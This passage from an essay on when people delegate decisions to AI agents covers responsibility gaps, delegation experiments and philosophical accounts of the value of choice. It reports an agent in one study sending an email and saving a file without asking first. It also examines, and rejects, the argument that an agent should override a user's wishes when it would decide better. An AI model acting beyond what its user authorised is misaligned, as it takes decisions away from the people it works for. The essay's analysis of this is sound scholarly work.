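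In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his company loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this particular delay, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold it responsible. He also thinks it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, which leaves a gap in responsibility for harms like this one.

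The weak point in Matthias's argument is how much a person has to foresee to be held responsible. A manufacturer can know that a lift that learns by trial and error will sometimes strand someone, even if it can't predict that the lift will strand a particular executive today. Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. Similarly, a developer may know how often an AI agent makes bad bookings, even if it can't predict which hotel the agent will book.

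*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes how other philosophers have tried to close the gap or deny that it exists. Some compare learning machines to trained animals or human subordinates, whose supervisors can be responsible for them without controlling every move. Daniel Tigard argues that there is no gap, because either someone can trace the harm to a responsible human or it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, think the debate partly repeats an older one about how much responsibility depends on reactions such as resentment.

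The kind of responsibility that is missing also matters. Danaher cites a European Commission report that distinguishes being to blame for a harm from having to explain it or pay compensation for it. If an AI agent buys a traveller the wrong ticket, an insurer can refund her and the developer can explain the error, even if nobody deserves blame.

Matthias's argument gives a user a reason to keep control only if other people will hold her responsible for what the agent does. In that case, it is only fair that she should be able to influence what it does. But if the developer agrees to take responsibility for the result, she can't use her own responsibility as a reason to make the decision herself.

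### Gaps that may be welcome

Danaher argues that it is sometimes better to leave a responsibility gap open when people face tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and any decision sacrifices something important. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, faces such a choice. Some philosophers say that she can't have a duty to do the impossible, or that the duty to save the patient with more years to live outweighs the other. Danaher, following Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, replies that such reasoning doesn't remove the conflict for the person who has to choose.

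Danaher describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that it isn't really tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Each has drawbacks, and handing the choice to another person may just shift the burden to them. He thinks a machine can sometimes take over the choice with less psychological and moral burden, provided people don't insist on finding a human to blame.

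This is a reason to delegate some decisions. It fits Hüholt and Szech's finding that people were more likely to delegate the donation when they found the choice difficult. It also helps explain why some people paid to have a stranger choose between two gambles they liked equally, though nothing tragic was at stake.

Danaher limits his claim to some cases and admits that some systems make tragic choices harder. Somebody still has to decide whether a hospital's software should favour the younger patient, and may find it worse to decide this for thousands of patients than for two. His argument also leaves some duty to answer for the result. A hospital could spare its doctors blame for individual choices and still have to explain its rules to families.

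### Decisions that need a human owner

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that some decisions need a human to take responsibility for them. When someone's life or liberty is at stake, leaving the decision to an AI can be an injustice even if human experts agree that it decided correctly. Susienka bases this on respect for human dignity and on people's shared vulnerability. A judge who sends someone to prison can understand what losing one's freedom means, and on this view she owes it to the defendant to bear the moral weight of that decision herself.

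Susienka focuses on people whose roles already give them obligations to others, such as judges, doctors and citizens. She argues that outsourcing their decisions degrades both the people affected and the people who should have decided. Her concern extends beyond accountability for mistakes. An appeals process and a compensation fund could deal with many errors, but neither would give a defendant a human being who had taken responsibility for sentencing her.

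The argument is easiest to accept when the human and the AI would decide equally well. If the AI were clearly better at choosing treatments, a patient might prefer it to a doctor who took full responsibility for a worse choice. Respect for the patient could then be a reason to let the AI decide, unless the doctor made the decision herself using the AI's advice.

Susienka's argument gives little support to an ordinary user's wish to keep control. The obligation to have a human decide is owed to the person whom the decision affects, so a judge must not hand sentencing to a machine, whatever the judge would prefer. A traveller who books a hotel for herself owes nobody a human decision, and if she books for friends, they would probably care more about the hotel than about who chose it.

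The argument also implies that a human signature is not enough. A judge who signs whatever a program recommends has nominal control over the sentence, but she has hardly taken responsibility for a decision she never considered. To do that, she would need enough time and information to form her own view, and the freedom to reject the recommendation.

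## What people keep from AI agents and what it costs them

People can let an AI agent do most of a task and still keep the last step. In the forecasting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who kept this small amount of control lost little accuracy. Keeping control may do more harm when an agent bargains with other people, because changing its offer also affects what those people can gain.

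### A bargaining game with three kinds of help

Zhu and colleagues put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each player values the colours differently and knows only her own values. On each of nine turns, one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. Players earn a bonus based on how much they add to the value of their original chips.

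In an invented example, Anna values a red chip at 20 cents and a green one at 50 cents, while Ben values both at 50 cents. If she gives him two reds for one green, she gains 10 cents and he gains 50. Swapping four reds for two greens would double both gains. Because there are only nine turns, players who trade a few chips at a time earn less than they could.

Each participant played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. The advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on the move the player had planned. The delegate moved for the player, who could not change or stop the move. Players could also decline help on any turn, and the others could not see whether they had used it. Because everyone tried all three kinds of help, differences in skill or taste between groups can't explain which kind they liked best.

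| Kind of help | Players who would choose it for another game | Share of offers players made with it | Change in the group's share of the possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | 55% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | +8.4 points |

The remaining 21% wanted no help. People who preferred the advisor often mentioned keeping control, while those who preferred the delegate liked having less to decide.

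The last column compares the groups with 72 earlier groups that had no AI and achieved 54% of the possible gains. Only access to the delegate raised gains significantly, and the evidence for this is not strong. If the delegate made no difference, a change this large would occur about 3% of the time, or 10% after Zhu and colleagues correct for making three comparisons. The estimate also looks rather high. It puts groups with access to the delegate at about 62% of the possible gains, although groups of three AI players reached only 59.5% in simulations and the human groups let the delegate make only half of their offers.

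The evidence that individual players gained is only suggestive. Access to the delegate raised a player's own gains by about a sixth on average, which could be chance. Zhu and colleagues also estimate the gain for people who actually used it. They take the average rise, 2.8 points, and divide it by the 64.6% of players who let the delegate make at least one offer:

2.8 ÷ 0.646 = 4.3 points

This calculation attributes the whole rise to those players, as if access did nothing for the others. But the others seem to have done slightly better than the players who used the delegate. They never let it make an offer, yet they gained 21.6% more than players in the groups without AI, though this difference too falls just short of statistical significance. Perhaps they benefited from the better offers that other people's delegates made. Zhu and colleagues accept that skilled bargainers may also have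 chosen to play by themselves.

### What players did with the AI's suggestions

Zhu and colleagues attribute the delegate's advantage to what they call a human filter. Players could not change the delegate's offers, but those who asked the advisor for an offer changed it 29% of the time, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Only 30.5% of those who used the coach revised their offer after its comments. When accepting or declining other people's offers, players kept to their first decision 96% of the time, even if the coach recommended the opposite.

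The figures fit this explanation only in part. Trades that players made with the advisor's help were about as common as the delegate's and nearly as valuable, with an average joint gain of 3.20 compared with 3.29. The gap was larger for trades that players proposed without any help, which were worth 3.11 in games with a delegate and 2.68 in games with an advisor. Zhu and colleagues think the delegate's good offers raised the standard of everyone's trading, but the same pattern would appear if better bargainers had chosen not to use the delegate. The AI also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider the advisor's suggestions.

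Some players may have kept their decisions because they doubted the AI, so a preference for control can't be assumed to explain the whole gap between 44% and 19%. Zhu and colleagues deliberately did not tell players that the AI bargained better than people usually do, and players who trusted AI more at the start used it more. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju likewise found in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) that people were much more likely to delegate when they believed the AI would be right. Overconfidence is a less likely reason for refusing help, since the players who wanted none were the least confident about their own bargaining.

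Some of the caution may also have been sensible. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small, even swaps show good faith, which matters among people who will deal with each other again. The game ended after nine turns, so such caution could only show up as a loss.

The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, in which groups had to reach a shared target or risk losing money. Groups succeeded more often when their members chose or programmed an agent to play for them, but most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves. According to the review, this may have been because the gains were so unequal. If so, participants objected to the unequal gains at least as much as to losing control.

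### Which parts of a task people would keep

Few people care about coloured chips, so the game is a poor guide to what they would want an agent to do with their messages or savings. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* asked 289 respondents about nine everyday tasks each, one from each area of life. For each task, they said how much they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They chose "the entire amount" in 15% of answers and "none" in 16%, so most answers fell in between.

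How much of a task people gave the AI varied a good deal by area. For travel, people gave it the whole task in 21% of answers and nothing in 10%. For mental health and emotional support, those figures were 10% and 32%. For personal finance, both figures were slightly higher than usual.

The survey distinguishes four things that people might keep or hand over:

- execution, or how much of the work the AI does
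- collaboration, or how far the person stays involved
- leadership, or how far the AI directs the work
- authority, or who approves or overrides important actions

A traveller could let an agent do all the searching and booking, but discuss the options with it, direct the search herself and insist on approving the payment. She would have delegated nearly all of the execution and very little else.

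The answers support this distinction. After the researchers controlled for other answers, respondents who thought a task needed close collaboration did not want the AI to do any less of it. Those who were happy for the AI to lead wanted it to do more. The evidence about authority is thinner because it comes from written comments rather than a dedicated question. One respondent wanted an AI to coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Respondents explicitly kept a right to approve, choose or override in only 8.8% of the comments, and asked the AI to carry out the task itself in 48%. People who wanted no AI involvement did not write these comments, so the survey may miss some of those who care most about authority.

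People's desire for automation was linked much more strongly to trust in the AI than to worries about fulfilment. On five-point scales, each extra point of trust went with wanting 0.47 points more automation, and each extra point of worry went with wanting 0.08 points less. This doesn't show that enjoyment rarely matters, because few people get much fulfilment from many of the 45 tasks, such as scheduling an appointment.

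People may also want to hand over a task without being willing to pay much for it. Respondents wanted more automation for travel than for work, but the median amount they would pay for a one-off service was $5 for a travel task and $15 for a work task.

### Delegation regret

People can regret delegating even when the agent does the job well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this delegation regret, which a user feels when the agent does something she would not have authorised, whether or not it made a mistake. The researchers gave 20 computer science students five tasks to complete using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can search files, write documents and send emails. All the students had used chatbots but had little experience of agents. After each task, the students rated it from 1 to 5.

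| Task | How well the agent did | Trust in the agent | Wish for it to ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit as a final assignment | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

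The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students named this as a concern, and 18 said they had wanted a preview, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still felt it should have stopped first in case they wanted to add or remove something. Eight students had a similar but milder reaction when the agent saved the schedule as a file without mentioning it, which surprised them.

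Pochampally and colleagues suggest that students react more to actions that other people can see and nobody can undo than to high stakes. Their evidence is that the students were least concerned about approval when checking the assignment, the task with the highest stakes. But in that task the agent only identified a file, and the student still decided whether to submit it, so the agent had little to ask about. The email also got the lowest quality rating, which may explain some of the discomfort. Every student did the tasks in the same order and used the same agent, which did not ask before sending.

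Still, the wish for approval was so much stronger for the email that poor quality is probably not the only reason. The email also goes out under the student's name, and the professor will probably hold her responsible for it. Reading it before it is sent would take her less than a minute, so keeping this step takes much less time than writing the email herself.

### Trading control for a better result

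In the student study, participants could keep control without giving anything up. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) made people weigh control against getting a better result. Participants rated their preference between a human expert and an algorithm on a seven-point scale. Each option might offer a better or worse result, and might or might not leave them the final say. The abstract reports 841 participants, but the samples in the three experiments add up to 631.

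| What participants were choosing | Shift in preference towards the option with the better result | Shift in preference towards the option with a final say |
|---|---|---|
| An imaginary investment, with an expected return of 21% or 3% (211 people) | 2.1 to 2.4 points | 0.5 to 0.7 points |
| A real investment of £1, with the same expected returns (210 people) | 1.9 to 2.0 points | no significant shift |
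| An imaginary date, with a match that was 95% or 75% accurate (210 people) | 1.2 to 1.3 points | 1.7 points |

Control mattered little to participants when they were investing money, but a great deal when they were looking for a date. Schaap and colleagues conclude that the trade-off depends on context, which seems right, but the size of the benefit matters too. A return of 21% is seven times as large as one of 3%, and hardly anybody would give up that much for a final say. If the choice had been between 4% and 3%, control might have mattered more. The experiments also tested only the right to approve or refuse someone else's pick. Participants could not choose the investment or the date themselves, so the results provide little evidence of how much they would have valued doing so.

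People may also want more control when they have to pay for each attempt. In *How Costs Influence Preferences for Control in Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, Wang and Lee (2026) analysed more than 1.8 million prompts from two image generators, Midjourney and BlueWillow. They compared the change in Midjourney users' behaviour after its free trial ended with what happened on BlueWillow. Midjourney's users began to guide the system more closely with precise prompts and relied less on random variations, even though some of the closer guidance cost more.

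Wang and Lee take this as a sign that users wanted control. The users seem to have wanted it mainly to get the right image, because someone who pays for every image has a good reason to describe the one she wants. The extra guidance also helped them get satisfactory images, so calling this under-delegation would be misleading. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result for people who shared a workspace with an AI partner. They mostly chose a partner whose behaviour they could adjust, and also judged it more effective.

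The effort of deciding has the opposite effect. *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control* (Dykstra, Exley and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment on investment choices. People, even experienced decision-makers, became more willing to let someone else choose when they had to consider the options. A traveller might therefore guide an agent closely if each search costs her money, but let it choose a hotel if she would otherwise have to read forty descriptions.

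### When keeping the final say costs little

Zhu and colleagues' players seem to have lost money by second-guessing an AI that bargained better than they did. People who know a subject well may lose much less. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 matches of a question-answering game in which 23 human experts teamed up with 16 AI agents. The experts could hand a question to the AI before seeing its answer, or decide whether to use its suggestion after seeing it.

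Experts failed to use correct AI suggestions in 3.7% of opportunities, and the AI misled them in 1.5%, so they leaned slightly towards their own judgment. Both kinds of mistake were rare, and teams of humans and AI did better than either alone.

This is good evidence that people don't always lose much by keeping the final say. It is weaker evidence about whether they are willing to give it up, because the 3.7% concerns suggestions they had already seen, and someone can make excellent use of an adviser but still refuse to let it act alone. Although the average was low, the rate of under-reliance rose to 60.7% when an AI suggestion agreed with an expert's wrong first answer. In disagreements, the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance at showing who was right.

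A final say can also protect people who would otherwise delegate too much. In the 2025 experiment *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, participants predicted what an AI would choose in various economic decisions. Their predictions were much closer to what people choose than to what the AI chose, and they tended to expect it to choose as they would. Someone who makes this mistake can end up worse off than with no AI at all. A user who sees the choice before it takes effect may notice that it isn't what she wanted.

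### Why wishes, choices and habits diverge

People's answers about control depend heavily on how researchers ask. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports a survey of more than a thousand people in several regions of the world. About eight in ten said that in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, they would prefer an AI that asks before acting, even if it is slower. Yet only 8.8% of the American comments mentioned approval or oversight unprompted. Differences in the people and tasks may explain part of the gap, but a question about permission also reminds people of what might go wrong. Survey respondents also didn't have to wait for the slower agent they said they would accept.

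Zhu and colleagues' players also used the delegate more than their stated preferences suggest. More than twice as many preferred the advisor to the delegate, but when the delegate was available they used it for 49% of their offers, close to the 55% they made with the advisor. Choosing one kind of help for a whole game is a bigger commitment than using it for one difficult turn, so a player who dislikes the idea of an AI acting for her may still let it act when she is stuck.

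Games have the opposite bias from surveys. Players bear the cost of their choices, but the games usually reward only one kind of result. A player who gives up a few cents to make her own offer isn't rewarded for enjoying it and learns nothing she can use the following week, though in real life she might care about enjoying the task and learning from it.

Neither method shows what people do after months with an agent. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. Experience may have made them more willing to delegate, or the most willing people may have been the first to try. In the chip game, though, players kept using the AI for their own offers at about the same rate but used it less and less to decide whether to accept other people's offers.

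The students who disliked the unannounced email had used the agent for less than an hour. After fifty good emails, they might no longer want to read each one before it is sent. Records of how people use coding agents can show whether habits change like this, but not whether people are happy with the change. *AI and Agency* (Iyer, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on research that separates people's long-term preferences from immediate desires that they often regret. Someone who approves everything an agent proposes late on a Friday may be acting on such a desire, and may still want to make those decisions herself.

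## Does respecting the preference conflict with the best outcome?

Suppose an AI agent reliably books better trips than its user does, and she still wants to book them herself. One view is that the agent should go ahead and book anyway, because it acts on her behalf and she will get a better trip. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. The AI agent would decide better for this person than she would.
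2. An agent acting for someone should do what makes things go best for her.
3. Who decides is no part of how well things go for her.

So the agent should decide.

If all three premises are true, her wish to book the trip herself doesn't matter. Rejecting any one of them blocks the argument, but the consequ

ence depends on which one is rejected. If the agent wouldn't decide better than she would, she can book the trip herself and still get the best outcome. If deciding for herself is part of what makes things go well for her, she gives up less by refusing the agent's help than the price of the trip suggests. And if an agent shouldn't always do what is best for its user, she may be entitled to book the trip herself even if it turns out worse.

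### Whether the agent would decide better

In most experiments on under-delegation, "better" has a clear meaning because the experimenter pays participants for only one kind of result. The developer of a travel-booking agent also has to pick something to measure, such as ticket price or how often users accept the agent's suggestions, but a low price or a high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee a good trip.

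The philosopher Daniel Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, uses film recommendations to discuss this problem. A streaming service's algorithm succeeds when people watch what it suggests, whether or not they value it much. It can also succeed by changing their tastes, because people tend to grow fonder of things they see repeatedly. Similarly, a traveller whose AI agent has booked the same hotel chain for two years may be happy with it, but that would be poor evidence that the agent chose better than she would have at the start.

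People may not notice when AI influences their opinions. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes an experiment in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI model biased towards one side. Their posts tended to follow the model's bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% noticed when it contradicted that opinion.

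The user may also know things that the agent doesn't. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person has far better means of knowing her own feelings and circumstances than anyone else. He added that outsiders must rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit her case.

Mill was thinking of neighbours and governments, which knew little about most people's private lives. An AI agent that has read ten years of a traveller's emails may know that she sleeps badly near main roads before she notices it. Villiger discusses proposed software that would predict a patient's wishes from her emails and social media posts, as well as from data about similar patients. He objects that it would still depend on generalisations about other people. But generalisations can sometimes predict a person's preferences more accurately than she can. The traveller's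 advantage over the agent is probably small in judging which hotel is quiet, and much larger in judging whether she wants to spend the weekend with her sister.

The comparison can also change over time, because people lose skills they don't use. Suppose the agent's bookings are each worth £10 more to a traveller than her own. She uses it for nine trips in a year and gains £90. She has to book the tenth herself, because the guesthouse takes bookings only by phone, and she is so out of practice that she does £120 worse than she would have a year earlier. She is £30 worse off over the year, even though delegating got her a better booking each time.

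There is some evidence that this happens at work. Buijsman and colleagues cite financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers, and about how to do tasks unaided, as they relied more on AI. They also cite auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software and were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. The first finding is self-reported, and the two groups of auditors may have differed in other ways. Neither finding shows how quickly a skill fades or whether it comes back with practice.

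Users may also become worse at noticing when the agent is wrong. Doctors who had relied on AI were less confident in their own diagnoses, and people who doubt themselves may hesitate to reject a bad suggestion. In a follow-up, Buijsman and colleagues question whether showing users how uncertain an AI system is would be enough, and recommend changing the system's role. In an example from their earlier paper, one radiologist and one AI system read breast cancer screening scans independently, and either could send a patient for more tests. This detected cancer more reliably than the usual two radiologists, and the radiologist still practiced reading every scan.

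Not every lost skill matters. Buijsman and colleagues accept that a programmer may forget how to write code by herself without real harm, provided she and the AI write better code together. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions and control their own values. A traveller who forgets how to compare fares is probably more like the programmer, so for many everyday purchases it is reasonable to accept that the agent would decide better.

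### Whether an agent should always do what is best for its user

Even if the agent would decide better, the decision may still belong to the user. Mill's central principle is that society may use force or social pressure against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not merely for her own good. Others may advise her, argue with her or beg her to reconsider, but not compel her.

Some of Mill's reasons for this depend on results. He thinks that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it usually does so wrongly and in the wrong place. That would be a weak objection to an AI agent with an excellent record. He also thinks that people develop judgment only by making choices, as they develop muscles only by using them. He says that replacing people with machines in human form would be a considerable loss, even if the machines could build houses, fight battles, try court cases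 and say prayers. This is a reason not to delegate everything, but it hardly shows that people should compare their own air fares. A traveller who lets an agent do that may spend the time on a decision that exercises her judgment more.

Someone who thinks an agent should do what is best for its user could agree with all of this, on the grounds that people's lives usually go best in the long run when others let them make their own choices. Mill regarded utility as the final test of moral questions, so he might not have objected to this reasoning.

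But his essay also suggests a reason that doesn't depend on results. He writes that a person's taste is as much her own concern as her opinion or her purse. A thief who would spend the money more wisely still has no right to the purse. Likewise, people can use their authority over a decision badly without losing it.

Mill was writing about force and social pressure, and an AI agent that books a flight uses neither. But the agent can act only because its user has given it access to her accounts. If she tells a human financial adviser not to buy a certain fund and he buys it anyway, he has done something wrong even if the fund doubles in value. An agent that books a trip she wanted to book herself goes beyond its instructions in the same way. The premise that an agent should do what makes things go best for the person it acts for is more plausible if it is limited to what she has authorised.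 With that limit, it no longer follows that the agent should decide against her wishes.

A user can authorise much, including the agent's refusal of some of her later requests. Before a holiday, she might tell it to block any purchase over £200, even if she asks for one after a few drinks. Mill thinks such arrangements have a limit, since nobody can validly sell herself into slavery, but a spending cap that she can lift when she gets home is well within that limit.

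### Whether it matters who decides

The remaining premise is that a trip is just as good for the traveller whoever chose it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, describes three kinds of value that a choice can have for the person who makes it:

- Instrumental value: choosing helps her get what she wants. Someone who orders her own dinner from a menu is more likely to get food she likes.
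- Demonstrative value: the result shows something about her. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, so that it reflects his feelings and his memory of what she likes.
- Symbolic value: being the one who chooses shows that she is competent. Scanlon might order for himself in an exotic restaurant, even though his more sophisticated friends would order better, to avoid revealing how little he knows.

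The instrumental value of choice doesn't conflict with the best outcome, because it consists entirely in getting a better result. If Scanlon's friends know the food and he doesn't, he has a reason to let them order. Choice can have the other two kinds of value even when someone else would choose better. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's present himself, although he accepts that she would probably get one she liked more if she picked it. He also wants to write his own lectures, although he concedes that a talented graduate student might do it better.

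In a later essay, *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), Scanlon adds that having a choice can be bad for a person. In the story of Sophie's choice, a guard makes a mother decide which of her two children will live. It would have been better for her if the guard had chosen, because nobody could then take the result as a sign that she loved one child more.

Economists have a related idea called procedural utility. Frey, Benz and Stutzer argue in *Introducing Procedural Utility* (2003) that people value the procedures that lead to outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. In *Beyond outcomes* (2005), Frey and Stutzer distinguish three sources of procedural utility that people can care about: how an institution makes decisions, whether they enjoy an activity in itself, and how others treat them along the way. A traveller might be glad that her friends voted on the destination, enjoy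 searching for a hotel, and appreciate the travel agent asking for her opinion.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent's trip is worth £100 to her and her own would be worth £90, but planning it herself is worth another £15:

agent decides: £100 + £0 = £100

she decides: £90 + £15 = £105

The agent books a better trip, but she is better off booking her own because of the £15, which a comparison of the trips alone would leave out.

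Procedural utility treats this £15 as a benefit to her. Scanlon's view differs slightly, because he wants to explain why choice matters without reducing everything to utility. A man might hate every minute of shopping for a present and still have a good reason to choose it himself. It would be odd to insist that choosing it must make his life go better. His reason is easier to understand as an objection to the idea that an agent should do only what is best for him.

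### Wishes that rest on mistakes

Someone who favours letting the agent decide could reply that many people want control only because they are mistaken about the facts. Say the traveller values planning at £15, but £9 of this comes from a false belief that checking fares every morning lowers them. Without that belief, the trip she plans herself would be worth £90 + £6 = £96 to her, less than the agent's £100.

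The £9 should count for less, since she wouldn't want to pay for an effect that doesn't exist. But that doesn't justify booking without her. Mill says that if someone is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, others may turn him back by force, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, they should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. The traveller is about to lose £4, and there is plenty of time to tell her how fares work. She may not believe it, as some people still think they influence a blind choice just after confirming that they can't, but a £4 loss would still be a poor reason to overrule her.

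A harder case is a user who tells her agent to send her savings to a caller pretending to be from her bank. Scanlon suggests four conditions under which a law that restricts people's freedom for their own good is likely to seem justified:

- People who make the choice are likely to suffer a very serious loss.
- The circumstances make choosing a poor way to avoid that loss.
- People lose little opportunity to express themselves.
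- The mistake is common enough that the law doesn't mark out any group as inferior.

Stopping the transfer until someone has explained the fraud to her seems to meet all four conditions. She could lose everything, and the caller is pressing her to act before she can think. Bank transfers are rarely a form of self-expression, and careful people fall for such frauds too. Refusing to let her book her own holiday meets none of the conditions, except perhaps the last.

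Scanlon also notes that people resent such restrictions most when they disagree that the choice is foolish. They may value different things from the majority. Some people see even a seat belt rule as a significant loss of freedom, though Scanlon considers that loss trivial. A developer who calls a user's preference a mistake should therefore be able to say which fact the user has got wrong.

### Whether a price for control settles the matter

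Counting control as part of the outcome removes the conflict only if we assume that people who keep a decision always value control more than what they give up. Under that assumption, a user who refuses an agent that would save her £500 must have valued making the choice at more than £500, and nobody could ever lose by keeping a decision. The claim that respecting people's wish for control is always best for them would then be true by definition, and it would not help a user decide whether to delegate.

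To avoid this, the value of control has to come from evidence other than the refusal itself, such as experiments in which people pay to choose. Suppose a user would give up 5% of an option's value to make the choice herself, which was the average in the experiment by Freundt and colleagues. On a £100 purchase, control is worth £5 to her. Counting that £5, she is £2 better off if she refuses an agent that would save her £3, but £15 worse off if she refuses one that would save her £20. For the typical participant, who hardly minded who chose, the conflict would start at savings of less than £1. For those who would pay to avoid choosing, even a delegate who did slightly worse could be the better option.

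Measuring how much people value control therefore makes the claim testable. If these figures are roughly right for everyday purchases, the claim is false as a general rule, because people sometimes lose more when their preference is respected than control is worth to them, particularly when the agent is much better at the task than they are.

However, prices from choices between lotteries leave out most of what Scanlon means by demonstrative value. They also depend on how much money people have. A student and a banker may care equally about choosing their own furniture, but the student will probably offer less for the right to do it. A price can also be based on a mistake, like the traveller's £9.

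The price at which someone would give up a choice doesn't show who has the authority to make it. A woman who would sell her bicycle for £50 still owns it until she agrees to a sale, so a stranger can't take it and leave £50 on the doorstep. Similarly, an agent needs a user's agreement before choosing for her, even if she might happily let it choose in return for a £20 saving.

### Informed preferences or opportunity

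When people make mistakes, their choices are an imperfect guide to what is good for them. Many economists therefore look at informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if she knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. John Harsanyi called these her true preferences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use a similar standard to defend nudges, which steer people towards an option without removing the others. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out.

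By this standard, an AI agent should book the trip that its user would book if she had full information and unlimited patience. This could justify ignoring her belief that checking fares lowers them, but it wouldn't automatically justify ignoring her wish to choose, because she might still want to choose after learning everything about fares.

The economist Robert Sugden rejects this standard. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he criticises economists for assuming that each person contains a perfectly rational decision-maker whose preferences economists could discover by removing the person's errors. People's choices often depend on how the options are presented, and when they do, there may be no answer to what they would choose without that influence.

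*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) gives an example of such an effect. People who have to reject one of two options often choose differently from people who have to accept one, although the options are the same. But Koralus points out that large effects of this kind are hard to find and that some shrink as people gain experience. A frequent flyer's preference for an aisle seat is probably stable enough for an agent to act on. Sugden's objection is stronger for unfamiliar choices, such as a first pension or a first house.

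Sugden proposes judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people. In his view, it is good for people to be able to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent. A traveller who prefers the coast on Monday and the mountains on Tuesday isn't necessarily making an error that somebody should correct.

This doesn't favour doing everything by hand, because an agent that the traveller can use or ignore adds to her opportunities. An agent that books against her wishes takes an opportunity away. An agent can also narrow her opportunities less visibly, by showing her only three hotels out of four hundred. She still chooses the hotel, but the agent has already made most of the decision. Seeing all four hundred wouldn't give her more opportunity, though, if she couldn't find the one she wanted. Koralus worries that people who rely on AI in this way could end up with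 "autocomplete for life". But he also thinks that people who refuse such help may find life too complicated to act effectively, especially when they compete with others who accept it.

The opportunity standard's weak point is that it does little for people who are mistaken about plain facts. If a traveller buys a cheap flight without realising that it lands two hours from her sister's house, her freedom to check a map is little help. Informed preferences are a better standard here, since she would obviously have wanted to know. They work less well when the supposed mistake is really a taste. If she spends £300 on concert tickets instead of paying it into her pension, an economist using informed preferences has to ask whether she would have done so with more self-control. Sugden sees no reason to treat the part of her that wants to save as more real than the part that wants to see the band.

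It seems sensible to rely on informed preferences for facts the user would be glad to learn, and on opportunity for what she wants from life. The concert tickets example shows that people won't always agree on which of the two is at issue. When they disagree, Mill's advice to warn her and let her decide has the advantage that nobody has to settle the question.

### A gift and a choice between two antibiotics

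Suppose an agent has read years of messages between two friends and could pick a birthday present that the recipient would like a little better than anything the giver would find. The agent would make the better choice if the only aim were to please the recipient. But a present the giver chooses also shows that she remembered a conversation from last spring and spent an afternoon in bookshops. A book that the agent chose and paid for by itself might be nicer, but it wouldn't show the giver's attention or effort.

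Both theories support letting the giver choose the present herself. She isn't mistaken about anything, and she would probably still want to choose if she knew how good the agent was. She can ask it for ideas without losing much, as long as she picks one because it suits her friend. If she needed a leaving present for a colleague she hardly knew, though, she might as well let the agent buy a voucher, since a voucher reveals very little about the person who bought it.

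A choice between two equivalent medicines has almost none of this expressive value. Walker's *Value of choice* gives the example of two very similar antibiotics. A patient gains nothing medically by choosing between them, and she is unlikely to feel that the choice shapes her life. An AI system can't make a better choice than she can, because neither antibiotic is better.

Walker argues that a patient may value being offered a choice even if she immediately tells the doctor to decide. He bases this on what Scanlon calls the symbolic value of choice. Denying someone a choice that other people get can imply that she is less competent or less important. This matters most for people who already struggle to be taken seriously, such as teenagers, migrants and older people whose memory is failing.

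Suppose a hospital's software picks one of the two antibiotics for every patient. That hardly seems insulting. But if the hospital programs it to ask everyone under 70 and choose for everyone older, the older patients have good reason to object, although they lose nothing medically. Informed preferences don't explain this very well, because the patients may not care which antibiotic they get. Nor does opportunity, because a second, nearly identical option adds little to what they can do. They object to the hospital treating them as if they couldn't decide.

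An offer is enough to meet this objection, so respecting the patient takes very little. Some patients may also want to make the choice themselves, like the people who paid to choose between two gambles they liked equally. Walker doesn't think patients can demand whatever they like. A doctor who won't prescribe a useless treatment to anyone isn't treating a particular patient as inferior.

### A choice of career

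Villiger divides choices into easy, hard and transformative ones. He assumes the AI system is unbiased and draws correct conclusions from its data, so his argument doesn't depend on the faults of current systems.

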